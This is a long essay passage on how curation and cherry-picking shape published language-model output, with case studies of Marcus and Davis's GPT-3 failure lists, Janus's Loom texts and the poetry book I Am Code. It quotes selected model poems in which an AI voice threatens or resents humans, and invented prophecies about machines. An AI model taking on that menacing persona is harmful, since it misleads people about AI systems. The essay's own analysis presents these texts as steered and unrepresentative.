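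Some of the grades are open to dispute. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink cold tomato soup using a pair of eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, this fails and the diner borrows a neighbor's spoon. The authors marked the continuation as a failure because nobody borrows a neighbor's spoon in a restaurant. But using eyeglasses to drink soup is also very unusual, and the prompt reads like the start of a comic story, so borrowing a spoon is a fairly restrained continuation. GPT-3 was a base model, but the authors often graded it as if they had asked an assistant for practical advice.

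The authors' main conclusion was that GPT-3 is unreliable. They expected defenders to reply that a different wording often gets the right answer, and they supplied an example themselves. When they framed the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe. They answered that users have "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. The selected failures are good evidence of this unreliability, even though the authors went looking for them, because a few absurd answers to simple questions are enough to show that nobody should rely on the program unchecked.

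Other claims in the article need stronger evidence. Marcus and Davis wrote that incoherence was GPT-3's "constant companion", a claim about frequency, but they had discarded the information that could have supported it. They also took a prompt from a 1972 doctoral thesis, in which two friends discuss whether to buy Jack a top, and concluded from GPT-3's failure that the problem was still beyond the reach of AI. A failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't do something. *GPT-3, Bloviator* also concluded that the model learns correlations between words "and nothing more". A list of bad answers can't establish this, especially when the full list has just as many good ones.

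Prompts could also improve the results. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, revisited questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, such as how many cookies there are when each plate holds one. The prompt set up a conversation with Stephen Hawking and described him as a very smart person who tended to answer correctly. GPT-3 handled all the questions well, with about one rerun because the program had frozen. The test was informal and covered only a few known questions, but it shows that GPT-3 could answer them.

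### Testing the failures again

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander ran the six prompts the magazine printed on an improved version of GPT-3. Four answers were correct, one was questionable and one was wrong. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) objected that a test consisting only of earlier failures can detect improvement but not decline.

They were right, though they slightly understated the problem. Suppose a model answers every prompt correctly half the time. If someone collects 20 prompts it failed and runs them again on the same model, it will get about ten right and seem to have improved from 0% to 50%. Alexander's test was open to this error. The newer model's correct answers included the dining table and the cigarette, which the 2020 model had also gotten right at one of its two settings. His results show that the newer model could solve problems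 the article had presented as beyond its predecessor, but they are a poor measure of how much better it had become.

Davis and Marcus reran the whole list of 80 prompts at a single setting and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, but the 2022 model did worse than the 2020 model on some prompts. One prompt described six frogs on a log, then said that two leave and three join. The 2020 model had correctly answered seven, while the 2022 model answered five.

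They concluded that the new model was only slightly better on these examples, though they also found it less variable and much less prone to bizarre answers. The comparison is fairer than Alexander's because it includes the old successes, but it is still rough. With 80 prompts, a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance. The grading may also have become stricter. In 2020, they did not penalize GPT-3 for repeating parts of the prompt, while in 2022 they did not count an answer as a success if it had a serious flaw of style. The list was also still the one that AI Dungeon had filtered, so neither the earlier 45% nor the new 50% measured a model's common sense.

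Davis labeled such material better in a separate collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022). He described its results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically", and reported leaving out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 gave the right answer. The record is incomplete, but readers can correct for the selection because they know its direction and roughly how much is missing.

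Selected failures tend to lose such labels as other people repeat them. Bowman found papers that cited scores on test sets built from a model's mistakes without mentioning how the sets were built, much as reposts of Ines's sentence dropped her note. Other papers left out the age of the model. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that small automatic additions to a text could fool programs that answered questions about it. By 2019, newer programs had cut the error rate on those tests roughly in half, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analyzing language models from a 2021 conference, and none of them examined a model newer than the summer of 2019. Anyone who reviewed the research at that time would have compared the successes of the latest models with the failures of an earlier generation.

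## Prophetic and self-referential texts made by choosing branches

The Guardian's editors cut up essays that GPT-3 had already finished. A writer can also select during generation by asking the model for several continuations at each step and keeping one, as Ines did with her ferry story. The best-known texts of this kind come from Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who began spending hundreds of hours with GPT-3 in 2020. They include a page of prophecies about godlike machines, an essay that describes its own making, and a Harry Potter story about magical books that hold many plots. A reader who knew OpenAI's models only from these three texts would think the models wrote about little except oracles, dissolving realities and themselves.

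### How Loom works

Any text can continue in many ways, as can each continuation, so the possible texts form a tree. In *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, Gwern Branwen points out that most programs hide this tree. An AI Dungeon player can erase a passage and go back, but sees only the current branch.

Janus built Loom to display the tree on screen. The tool's documentation, *loom*, defines it as "an interface for writing branching texts with generative language models". Suppose Ines pastes in her opening about the night ferry, which becomes the root of the tree, and asks for four continuations of one paragraph each. Loom gets them from the model and places them below the opening. Ines reads them and picks one. Loom then sends the model the opening and the chosen paragraph together, and four new continuations appear below that paragraph.

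If the story gets dull after six rounds, she can return to any earlier fork and open a branch she passed over, or ask for more branches there. She can also rewrite a passage in place, rearrange the tree or combine it with another. Loom also lets her change a hidden "memory" at any point. The model receives this text, but it doesn't appear in the story.

In each round, the model receives only the text along one path through the tree, as a single continuous document, with no sign that a person picked every paragraph from a set of four. This is why Ines's taste for eerie passages carries over from one round to the next, as it did with the ferry story.

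In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) explain the thinking behind tools like this. They describe language models as "multiverse generators" and discuss what they learned from building and testing a branching interface for GPT-3. They wanted to help people write and explore non-linear fiction, for which it hardly matters whether the chosen path is typical.

Loom's own documentation showcases generated text. After defining the tool in one sentence, Janus introduces it with generated lines, including "Loom is a poem, and a poem is a clone of a universe." Janus credits these lines to a particular 45-minute session and links to it. Most people who publish such lines give less information about their source.

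### The prophecies page

Janus's "prophecies" page lists about 95 quotations by date, from 8 A.D. to 2026. In the first, from Ovid's *Fasti*, a poem about the Roman calendar, the god Janus explains that beginnings carry omens and that words have weight. In the second, from the Mayan *Popol Vuh*, the gods decide to dim the sight of the people they made, who have become too much like gods. The next two are Milton's claim that books contain a potency of life and Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that language grows into an independent force.

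The twentieth-century quotations introduce machines. The statistician I. J. Good predicts an ultraintelligent machine that handles language well, and Italo Calvino imagines a literature machine. Stanisław Lem's fictional supercomputer Golem XIV lectures about itself. The philosopher Nick Land describes an artificial intelligence that already lurks in the future and draws people towards it. George Dyson, a historian of computing, reports an engineer's remark that his company was scanning books for an AI to read. The narrator of a 2019 piece by the writer ctrlcreep is a sentence that knows it is a sentence. It copies the previous line several times, then refuses to continue.

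Roughly a third of the entries are dated before 2020, and nearly all of these concern living language, machine minds, prophecy or self-aware texts. Janus chose them because they seemed to anticipate GPT and Janus's own ideas about it. They are enough to establish the motifs without any generated text, and they give a base model a great deal to continue.

The format contributes even more to the prophecies than the subject matter does. The dates rise, so the natural next entry has a later date, and once the list passes the present, every new entry has to be a message from the future. Even a model with no tendency towards prophecy would have to write prophecies or end the list. The entries also need speakers, so the prophecies are attributed to scientists, novelists and bloggers.

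Some later entries closely resemble the quotations that Janus started from:

| Motif | Earlier quotation | Later entry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that write | Isaac Asimov, 1990: a machine writes the narrator's diary better than he does | Attributed to Anthony Burgess, 2020: Kafka liked the idea of a machine that could read and write |
| Words with power over people | Ovid: the augur listens for the first word, and words have weight | Attributed to David Graeber, 2025: stories pull people wherever the stories want them to go |
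| Many minds becoming one | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, 1955: a single thinking envelope encloses the Earth | Attributed to Edsger Dijkstra, 2025: a machine promises that everyone will become part of it |
| A text aware of itself | ctrlcreep, 2019: a sentence narrates its own life | The same Dijkstra entry: the narrator realizes that the machine is generating the entry in his voice |
| A machine reaching back from the future | Nick Land, 1993: the machine is already waiting there | Unattributed, 2026: a narrator suspects that a machine is rewriting history |

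The pairs in the table show that each of these motifs appeared in human writing before the model produced it. Because the pairs are hand-picked, they can't show how closely the later entries follow the earlier ones in general. *Claude's dark spiritual AI futurism*, which reran the prompt on a later model, warns that its results, also hand-picked, don't represent what the model generally says.

Readers cannot tell from the page where the human writing ends. A note at the top reads "some quotes are apocryphal", but no label marks which ones. Burgess died in 1993, so the passage dated 2020 can hardly be his, and Dijkstra and Graeber had also died years before 2025. But genuine quotations appear after the false Burgess one. The entries for 2022 include remarks by Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed that the company's LaMDA system was a person. They also include a passage that an anonymous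 4chan user claimed to have gotten from LaMDA. The page credits it to LaMDA "purportedly" and does not establish who or what wrote it.

The dates don't reliably show which entries are generated either. An entry dated several years ahead had to be invented when Janus first posted it. But Janus has since added real quotations for some of the years that have passed, and some entries dated before the turn to prophecy are also generated. Every date on the page has now passed. A reader can safely rule out the entry in which Google, Microsoft and IBM vanish on August 13, 2026, but most of the others describe a mood or an idea and can't be checked against events.

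Adding real quotations later also changes how the generated ones read. If Janus picks a remark from 2023 because it suits the page, the prophecies around it will seem to be coming true. This is a reasonable way to extend an artwork, but it provides no evidence that the generated passages predicted anything.

A motif also recurs across the page's entries. An entry for 2025, attributed to Branwen, introduces Mu, an imaginary "multiverse optimizer" at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a real nonprofit in Berkeley. Mu returns in several entries for 2026, including a staff conversation, a long machine log and the confession of someone who may be a time-traveling AI. The model presumably had the earlier Mu entries in its context when it generated the later ones. If so, the entries look like several witnesses describing the same machine only because a base model was continuing its document.

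### Language Ex Machina

The prompt for *Language Ex Machina* was much shorter. Janus gave code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on prose and program code, only a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the symbol ">". Many websites use that symbol to mark a quotation, and the essay opens with one attributed to the novelist William Gibson. More quotations appear throughout, attributed to figures such as Feynman, Heidegger and Hinton. Readers who knew their work quickly suspected that at least some of the quotations were fake.

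The essay begins as a fairly sober discussion of language as a kind of program. It then compares a model's choice of the next word with measurement in quantum physics, before breaking up into warnings, unfinished notes and a retelling of the Tower of Babel. One passage describes the essay's own voice as "uncannily that of a prophet".

A heading and a symbol can explain little of this, so the rest must come from the model's training and Janus's choices. Janus discloses those choices in the preface, which calls the essay "not raw but curated model output" and mentions occasional small edits. Janus continued only passages that made some kind of sense and were "revelatory in some dimension", because a worse passage would have harmed the ones generated after it.

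The preface also says that Janus was looking for certain ideas they had never seen in writing but believed the model could reach, and chose passages "with something like a destination in mind". Janus later told a reader that the content was "very much due to me", despite having written almost none of the words. Most of the ideas were Janus's own, or too similar to them to be a coincidence, although Janus had never told the model about them.

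This admission matters because a curator who knows where the text should end up can supply an idea without typing any of it, much like the guides who picked answers when Wen and colleagues tested whether models could arrive at known research ideas. The theory of language in the essay is therefore largely Janus's, even if it seems to be the model's own.

Janus does credit *Language Ex Machina* with one idea that was new to them, the comparison between sampling words and quantum measurement. They later found a similar notion in a book by the physicist Seth Lloyd, and thought the essay was probably the first text to apply it to GPT. A curator can't steer towards an idea they don't have, so the comparison must have appeared in one of the branches before Janus could choose it. This is decent evidence that the model could produce an idea that interested an expert user, but the number of uninteresting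 ideas Janus rejected along the way is unknown.

The passage most likely to unsettle a reader describes how the essay was made. It says that an "(analyst)" selected whatever seemed significant and fed it back into the model as the seed for more text, which is roughly what Janus did. But it also says that the analyst heavily edited the text and dropped every irrelevant sentence, while Janus's preface mentions only occasional small edits. If the preface is right, the generated account is partly wrong and is not a reliable record of the method.

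Its partial accuracy is also less surprising than it seems. An essay about a text-generating machine will probably describe how someone operates it, and feeding the output back in is an obvious method. Janus read every branch, knew exactly how the essay was being made, and wanted revelatory passages. A branch that happened to describe the procedure would therefore have been very hard to pass over, unlike one that described a different procedure.

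Readers disagreed about the result. One dismissed it as babble that curation could not improve, and pointed to its false quotations. Janus answered that several people had called it one of the most profound things they had ever read. The dispute was about the quality of the chosen path, and partly about the preface, where readers are asked to trust that everything in the essay is there for a reason. Only Janus was in a position to say what the discarded branches were like.

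### The Dittomancy story

The Harry Potter story reached far more people because Scott Alexander quoted it in a 2022 blog post, *Janus' GPT Wrangling*. Janus had prompted GPT-3 with part of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan novel in which Harry investigates magic scientifically, and generated a new chapter. In it, Professor Quirrell lectures on "Dittomancy", the making of magical books that hold many possible stories at once. He describes spirits who exist only on a book's pages and argue with one another. One of his slides begins to type itself, and he pulls it away before it can finish.

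Alexander introduced the story by asking whether characters can work out that they are inside GPT-3, and said it was the closest case he had seen. After the excerpt, he asked how the model had reached "this level of self-awareness" and answered that it was a "rigged demo". Janus had used Loom for a long time and chosen a favorite, and Alexander had then "selectively quoted the best parts of it".

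The excerpt passed through at least four rounds of selection. Janus first chose among continuations as the story grew. Janus then chose a favorite, though Alexander's wording leaves it unclear whether that means the best path through one tree or the best of many stories. Alexander chose this story over the others he had seen because it came closest to the self-awareness he wanted to discuss. Finally, he cut it to the best passages. The earlier choice of opening also matters, since Yudkowsky's Harry already puzzled over the hidden rules of his world.

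All four rounds favored strange and self-referential passages, so their effects multiply. The first could probably have had by far the largest effect. If Janus had picked from four continuations at each of twenty steps, the choices could have raised a motif's share by a factor of up to a trillion, whereas picking the best of fifty finished stories could raise it at most fiftyfold. The real numbers are unknown. One reader of Alexander's post complained that without a count of the branches, it was impossible to know how impressed to be.

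Janus usually publishes a count of this kind, in bits. Each choice of one paragraph out of four adds 2 bits to the total. The Dittomancy story has no count, perhaps because Janus made it before writing the code that keeps the tally.

Another reader objected that the tally leaves out failed searches. Suppose a curator gets a good passage after two choices, for 4 bits, then searches hundreds of other branches for something better, fails, and publishes the first passage. The tally is still 4 bits. The objection is weak for branches of a single tree. With four branches at each of two forks, there are only sixteen paths of that length, and the published passage is one of them however long the curator spends exploring deeper ones. The objection is serious when a curator abandons whole trees. Publishing the best of a hundred trees involves a further choice worth up to 6.6 bits, which the tally for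 the published tree doesn't include. This omission could affect a favorite chosen after long use of Loom.

Even without the selection, the excerpt would be weak evidence of self-awareness. Harry mostly repeats Quirrell's explanation back to him, and that explanation is about other people's books. Quirrell comes closer to self-awareness when he warns Harry that part of him has dreamed the universe into existence. Neither character says that a machine is writing him. Readers make that connection, partly because they know where the story came from and have just read Alexander's question.

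The magic also resembles Loom at least as much as it resembles GPT-3. Quirrell's book holds "an entire collection of possible narrative branches", which describes well what Janus had on the screen. The model had access only to the path so far, though it could have learned about branching stories from the many that people have written. Janus had built a tool for branching stories and was choosing what to keep.

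Branches also appear in the other two texts. A wanderer in *Language Ex Machina* follows a path through a web that forks like a tree, and a prophecy dated 2023 compares possible futures to a tree's branches. One person curated all three texts with the same tool and the same interests, so they are far from three independent observations, and the repeated image may not reflect a tendency of the model.

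### Self-reference without selection

Alexander thought that GPT-3 also produced self-referential text without help, and passed on Janus's explanation. The model is writing a story set in Victorian times and mistakenly has a character take out her cell phone. Because it learned from human writing, it in effect continues the story as the sort of human document in which a Victorian lady would own a phone. That is more likely to be a dream, a simulation or a science fiction story than a realistic novel, and characters in those often remark that something is wrong with their world. So the lady begins to wonder whether she is dreaming. Alexander calls each step "predictable and non-spooky", which seems right.

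A second route starts with repetition. Older models often got stuck repeating the same sentence. People wrote about this failure online and quoted examples, and some of those discussions ended up in GPT-3's training text. When GPT-3 gets stuck in the same way, one plausible continuation is a remark that a language model wrote the passage above.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose one training document in 100,000 discusses machine-generated text, and 20% of those documents quote a long run of repetition. Among all other documents, suppose only one in 100,000 contains such a run. Before any repetition, the chance that a document is about machine-generated text is 0.001%. Once a long run of repetition has appeared, Bayes' rule puts the chance at

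(0.00001 × 0.20) / (0.00001 × 0.20 + 0.99999 × 0.00001) ≈ 17%

A subject that almost never comes up would then become likely, even with no curator and no self-knowledge in the model. The remark would be true, but the model would produce it for the same reason that it follows "once upon" with "a time".

The explanation is plausible, but Alexander gives thin evidence for it. He describes the Victorian story but doesn't quote an example. For the second route, he quotes Janus's attempt to generate documentation for Loom, in which the text collapses into a column of "and" and then introduces an essay about how to use GPT-2. That fits the explanation, but the document was already about a tool for writing with language models, so GPT-2 might well have come up anyway. The same collapse in a story unrelated to language models, such as one about a ferry, would have been much better evidence.

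The first route would not be hard to test. A researcher could take a few hundred story openings, add an anachronism to half of them, generate one continuation for each, and have someone who doesn't know the purpose count the characters who question their reality. If Janus is right, the openings with an anachronism should produce clearly more of these characters.

Even if the mechanism is real, curation can strengthen its effect. A curator who likes strange branches will keep the Victorian lady's phone, which someone who wanted a competent novel would delete. Keeping it leaves an inconsistency in the text, and after several rounds there may be so many that a dream or a simulation is the only sensible explanation. Janus appears to have worked this way, letting stories drift into incoherence and then letting the incoherence shape what came next. The characters' doubts may then follow naturally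 from the inconsistencies that the curator kept.

### What the explorers claim

Janus and others who explore base models in this way have a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking because they never hid it. The prophecies page carries a warning about false quotations, *Language Ex Machina* explains its selection rule in the preface, and Alexander called his own example rigged. Publishing a tally of bits discloses more than The Economist or The Guardian did. The disclosures have gaps, above all on the prophecies page, but a reader who mistakes these texts for random samples has usually missed a plain statement by the person who made them.

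Their aim also justifies a good deal of selection. They want to find out what a model can produce, which doesn't require a representative sample. A random sample of GPT-3's output in 2020 would have been mostly ordinary web text, and would have given little hint that the model could keep up a pastiche of Yudkowsky while inventing a theory of magical books.

Most of their central claims are therefore existence claims. One is that GPT-3 can write fiction whose characters suspect that their world is artificial. Another is that a person can steer a model to a particular idea through selection alone. *Language Ex Machina* is a striking example of this if Janus's account of the process is accurate. The second claim requires heavy curation, because an essay that arrived at Janus's ideas without any selection would not be evidence that selection can steer a model.

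The texts are much weaker evidence for claims about frequency. According to Janus, characters become aware of their situation "most often" after the model makes a mistake. This ranks the causes of such stories but doesn't establish how common the stories are. It could be true whether 60% of mistakes or one in a thousand led a character to doubt reality. The claim that a stuck model will "sometimes" identify its output as machine-made is so modest that a single uncurated case would nearly establish it.

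Janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3 and read a vast number of rejected branches, so Janus must have had a fair idea, which readers lack, of what the model usually wrote. That impression deserves some weight, but people remember uncanny passages better than dull ones. Many of the rejected branches also came from trees that Janus had already steered toward peculiar text, so they were not a representative sample of what other users would get.

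Alexander's post also contains a much better frequency claim, which anyone with access to the model could have tested in a few minutes. He reports that when Janus asked InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, for a random number, it almost always chose 63. The model gave 63 a probability of 36%, and when it chose something else, it was usually 66. Alexander adds that the model settles on a different number when the request is worded differently. He gives no such figure for how often characters begin to suspect that a machine is writing them.

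## A poetry book with a known rejection rate

*I Am Code* (2023) is a book of poems by code-davinci-002, the base model Janus had used for *Language Ex Machina*. Its editors were the journalist Brent Katz, the farmer Josh Morgenthau, and the humorist and screenwriter Simon Rich. By their rough count, they generated more than 10,000 poems and printed fewer than 100. They also explained much of their method, so the book is a good test of how much readers can learn from a known rejection rate.

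The figures come from *First ever AI-written poetry anthology is bleak and alarming*, a New York Post report from September 2023. The report dates the start of the project to 2021, a year too early, so a second source for its numbers is useful. In a review on the Goodreads page for *I Am Code* (2023), a reader writes that the editors admit to choosing roughly 100 poems from about 10,000.

Dan Selsam, a childhood friend of Rich's who worked at OpenAI, had shown the three the model at a wedding in April 2022. At first they asked it to imitate famous poets. In *The New Poem-Making Machinery*, an essay published in The New Yorker that June, Rich recalls that they gradually came to think of the program as an artist and wondered why it shouldn't write as itself (quoted on the blog Althouse, 2022). Rich also estimates in the essay that about 90% of the output was boring, repetitive or plagiarized.

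The book's editors promised not to "trim, combine, rewrite, or revise" any poem. If they kept to that, the model produced every poem in one piece, unlike The Guardian's op-ed. The editors "almost always" used a temperature of 0.7 and a maximum length of 256 tokens, which is somewhat under 200 words, according to the publisher's author page, Hachette Book Group's *code-davinci-002*. They left the other settings at their defaults. According to another Goodreads review's summary of the book's closing notes on method, low temperatures gave formulaic poems, while high ones could give strange symbols, web code or death threats in capital letters.

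The largest gap is that the book doesn't print the prompts word for word. One Goodreads reviewer wished the editors had done so, as Rich had in The New Yorker.

### Asking for more of the same

Daily Maverick's *The tortured ‘I’ in AI*, an extract from Morgenthau's part of the introduction, describes how the collection was made. By August 2022, Morgenthau was reading hundreds of the model's poems a day, and some of them were disturbing. That fall, the three friends decided to help the model compile a book of its "dark and troubling poetry". They told it what they liked about its poems and encouraged it to write about themes that intrigued them. Later, they only told it which poems they liked best and asked for more like those.

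The model retains nothing from earlier runs, so the editors could give it information only through the prompt. They added their favorite poems to the text it continued. Ines did much the same with her ferry story, but she fed back single passages instead of whole poems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model writes a dark poem 10% of the time when all the examples in its prompt are cheerful and 60% of the time when they are all dark. If editors keep adding their favorite dark poems to the prompt as examples, 60% of the new poems will be dark before the editors reject any, compared with 10% if they add cheerful favorites. In either case, the editors could honestly report that they were only reading what the model wrote.

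The feedback therefore also shaped the 99% of poems that the editors rejected. Even if someone published all 10,000 poems, much of the share of dark ones might come from the examples the editors had earlier chosen for their prompts. Only poems from before the feedback began, or from prompts without examples, could indicate how often the model wrote dark poems without this encouragement.

The prompt also steered the model toward particular themes. David Kestenbaum, who interviewed Rich for the radio program This American Life in 2024, quoted part of it. After showing the model imitations they liked, the editors told it to write in its own voice about the good and bad sides of its life, its existential worries and, most of all, its "ambivalence about the human world". They had asked almost by name for the two themes that Morgenthau says kept appearing in the poems, the model's tortured relationship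 to its identity as an AI and its ambivalence toward its human creators.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether the prompt already had this wording when Morgenthau noticed the themes. If it did, the model was following instructions. If the editors wrote the wording afterwards, the themes first appeared without it, and the prompt then carried the editors' early impression into every later poem.

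### What the rejection rate allows

Suppose for simplicity that the editors printed 100 poems out of 10,000 and that all 100 were dark. They would have had 200 dark poems to choose from if 2% of the output was dark, and 8,000 if 80% was. They could have filled the book either way, so the darkness of the printed poems barely helps a reader tell the two rates apart.

Rich's estimate of quality narrows the range a little. If 90% of the poems were unusable, the editors had about 1,000 decent ones. Assuming dark poems were no better or worse than the rest, if 2% of the output was dark, only 20 poems would have been both dark and decent. The editors would have needed a rate of at least 10% to fill the book. This limit is uncertain because Rich made the estimate early in the project, when most of the requests were for imitations, and the share of good poems may have risen once the prompts included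 examples. The editors may also have rated poems higher because they were dark. The limit also applies to output the editors had already steered.

The same estimate implies that quality explains only part of the rejections. The editors turned down nine out of ten of the about 1,000 decent poems, so they must have had another reason. They had said that they wanted a dark book.

Not all of the book is dark, though. Reviewers on Goodreads describe a hopeful final poem in which a machine tells humans that both are singing about the same thing. They also quote a poem that opens with the speaker naming Google Maps as its favorite app. Because the book includes poems like these, the editors needed fewer dark ones.

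With little extra work, they could have estimated how many of the poems were dark. If they had drawn 200 of the 10,000 poems at random and found that half were dark, the true share would have been within about 7 percentage points of 50%. Larger counts are feasible too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) analyzes about 5,700 poems generated from fixed prompts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

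### Signs of a real tendency

Morgenthau had read the rejected poems, so his account of them deserves some weight. He writes that some were benign or nonsensical, but that many were close in tone to a poem he prints. The model wrote that poem when the editors asked simply how it felt about humans. The poem begins "they forgot about me", repeats "my creator is dead" nine times, and then repeats "HELP ME" until it ends.

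The repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because base models of that period often got stuck on a line, and a temperature below 1, such as 0.7, makes this more likely. Readers recognize the malfunction in a poem about potatoes, but it reads as panic when the repeated line is a plea for help. Rich's essay had listed repetitive poems among the 90% that weren't worth keeping, yet this one became a highlight of the introduction.

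Rich and Katz also found similarly grim poems on their own. This makes it less likely that Morgenthau had just focused on a few unusual poems, but the three were friends working on the same project with the same model, and probably with similar prompts. Each could also have seen many grim poems even if the model rarely wrote them. If 2% of poems are dark, someone who reads 300 a day will see about six dark ones, which is enough to notice a theme and start looking for it.

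The New Yorker essay is a useful comparison because it appeared months before the editors set out to make a dark book. It includes ten poems in the model's own voice, which Rich counted among the group's favorites. About half are fearful, domineering or unsettling. In one, robots rule the Earth with an iron fist. The others are friendly. In one of these, the speaker hopes to stay friends with humans, and in another it makes a sunset for the reader. The editors ran a prompt about the model's desires at least twice. In one result, the speaker wants to be free of humans and their petty concerns, and in another it wants to do its job and be loved. When they let the model choose the topic, the poem began "The world is a beautiful place".

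Like the book, the ten favorites are not a random sample. The essay also credits some of its poems to text-davinci-002, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and some of the friendly poems may have come from that model. Even so, the same people published a mixed selection in June, so the book is dark at least partly because they later decided to collect dark poems.

There is also good reason to expect that the model had some real tendency to write dark poems. Rich told Kestenbaum that this was probably because its training text included science fiction writers' ideas of what an AI would feel. Kirkus Reviews' *I AM CODE* similarly found that the poems sounded exactly like what people had imagined robots would feel since Philip K. Dick and Isaac Asimov. A poem about a resentful machine is therefore a likely continuation of a heading that announces a poem by an AI about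 humanity. Dark poems could then be frequent under that heading and rare under others. The New Yorker essay, for example, includes a poem about steroids in the style of Pablo Neruda that compares the users to happy potatoes.

### The cheerful poem

Kestenbaum raised the objection about steering with Rich, saying that the editors could have asked for poems about how much the model loved humans. Rich answered that they had asked for "a cheerful, upbeat poem about how it feels about humans", and the result began "I think I am a god." The speaker claims the power to end the world and erase the reader's life, and the poem ends up repeating "I am the god."

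This poem is better evidence than most of the others in the book because the result went against the request. The editors describe the model as "untrained" when it wrote the poem, apparently meaning they had given it no favorites to imitate. If so, their feedback can't explain the result. The poem is enough to show that the model could write something menacing when asked for something cheerful.

This is still only one poem, and the editors don't say how many times they ran the prompt. If they ran it once, a rate of menacing poems below 5% would be surprising, but any rate from 5% to 100% would fit the result. If they ran it twenty times and remembered the worst poem, the lower limit falls to about 0.3%.

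The test also can't distinguish hostility from a failure to follow instructions. Base model outputs often don't reflect an adjective in the prompt, and the request still named an AI as the author and humans as the subject. A hundred runs of the prompt would have shown how often the output was menacing, and another hundred with a gardener as the author would have shown how much of the menace came from the AI byline.

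Blake Lemoine, the former Google engineer, suggested to Morgenthau that the poet they had found was one of many voices within the model. Morgenthau compared the model to a bucket of crabs, with the poet as "just the one we helped escape". He wrote that if he and the other editors had thrown out the disturbing poems, fed the most upbeat ones back to the model and praised them as life-affirming, they might have brought out a different voice and ended up with a different book.

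Here, one of the people who selected the poems states the problem directly. Morgenthau suspected that the cheerful crab would have been harder to free, and cited the poem about being a god as his reason. He may have been right, but to find out, the editors would have had to praise cheerful poems just as persistently for the same number of rounds. Few people can run that experiment now, because OpenAI withdrew the model from general use in March 2023 and afterwards gave access only to researchers it approved.

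The editors concluded that they had influenced the poems but were "not convinced" that they had written them. They have a fair claim, since they supplied none of the wording. They also considered themselves more hands-off than typical editors, especially after they stopped giving explicit feedback. But stopping may have changed little, because the chosen poems were still in the prompt. Through those choices, the editors could change the subject of the next thousand poems, which an ordinary editor doesn't do even when correcting every line.

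The editors also arranged the poems into chapters that run from the machine's birth, through alienation and a vendetta against mankind, to an attempt at peace. The model generated the poems in many separate runs that were not based on this plot, so the speaker's growing anger from chapter to chapter reflects the order the editors chose.

### What readers heard about the process

The US publisher's page for the book, Hachette Book Group's *I Am Code* (2023), advertises "an autobiographical thriller written in verse by an AI itself". Hachette says that over a year the model told the three friends its life story and its opinions on mankind. The page gives the temperature setting but not the number of poems generated. In its pitch for the book, *I AM CODE*, the literary agency Agence Eliane Benisti promises "unprecedented insight" into consciousness. The pitch also quotes generated text, selected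 by someone, in which the model claims to have control over what it wants to say.

The blurb for the UK edition of Katz, Morgenthau and Rich's *I Am Code* mentions that the editors "honed its poetical output". It then expresses the hope that readers will take the book as a warning that AI could threaten human survival. If this honing favored dark poems, the book's dark tone is weak support for that warning.

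Rich made an explicit claim about frequency while promoting the book. In *I'm a Screenwriter. These AI Jokes Give Me Nightmares*, an essay for TIME, Rich wrote that programs like this one seem to want to murder humans and talk about it "a lot, even when you ask them to be nice". Rich is a humorist, but the essay presents the fear as sincere. Rich also notes that the book had passed an internal and an external fact check. A fact-checker can confirm that the model produced the printed poems, but confirming "a lot" would also require counting the poems that weren't printed.

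The press exaggerated the claim further. Morgenthau had written that he read hundreds of poems a day and that *some* disturbed him, but the New York Post reported "hundreds of angry poems each day". The newspaper also cut the poem about being a god to three lines, leaving out the speaker's promise to rebuild what it destroys. Near the end of the article, the Post did report that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 poems were chosen. The Poet's List's *First ever AI-written poetry anthology is bleak and alarming* (2023) reposted the first part of the article, including the claim about hundreds of angry poems, but ended before these figures.

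Critics were more skeptical, and sometimes too confident. A 2024 essay in PN Review, a British poetry magazine, pointed out that the speaker has feelings in one poem and cannot feel in another. This is a strong point against the idea of a single voice, because the contradiction remained even after the editors had selected and arranged the poems as one speaker's life story. But the essay also concluded that the book reflects its producers' juvenile idea of AI poetry "and little more". Nobody outside the project had the evidence to rule out that a tendency in the model also shaped the book, and the cheerful-poem test gives some reason to suspect that one did. The essay also treated the book as about the best that machine poetry had achieved. However, the editors were looking for dark poems and, by their own account, were not experts in poetry, so the book is a poor guide to the quality of the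 model's best poems.

Knowing the method did not always change how readers saw the model. One Goodreads reviewer described the editors' training process in detail, including the temperature settings and the bucket of crabs, and recognized that another crab might have had an entirely different voice. The reviewer still called the model "raw and unfiltered" and was troubled that the voice the AI found was brooding and afraid of people.

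## Experiments comparing chosen outputs with random ones

Nobody outside the project can compare the poems in *I Am Code* with the roughly 9,900 its editors rejected. An experiment can make such a comparison by keeping the model and prompt the same and changing only how people select the outputs. Researchers began running such experiments soon after GPT-2 appeared.

### Poems from the same GPT-2 outputs

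Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested whether people could tell GPT-2's poems from human ones. They cited the criticism of The Economist's interview as an example of why selection might matter. In their first study, they paired GPT-2 poems they had picked themselves with poems by untrained writers. Judges correctly identified the human poem 50.2% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would give. On its own, that result would suggest that GPT-2's poetry passed for human.

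Köbis and Mossink set GPT-2 a harder test in their second study, using poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. They gave the model the first two lines of each poem and generated several continuations. One group of judges saw the continuation that the two researchers agreed was best, while another saw one drawn at random from the same outputs. Each judge read ten pairs of poems and could earn €0.50 for a correct answer.

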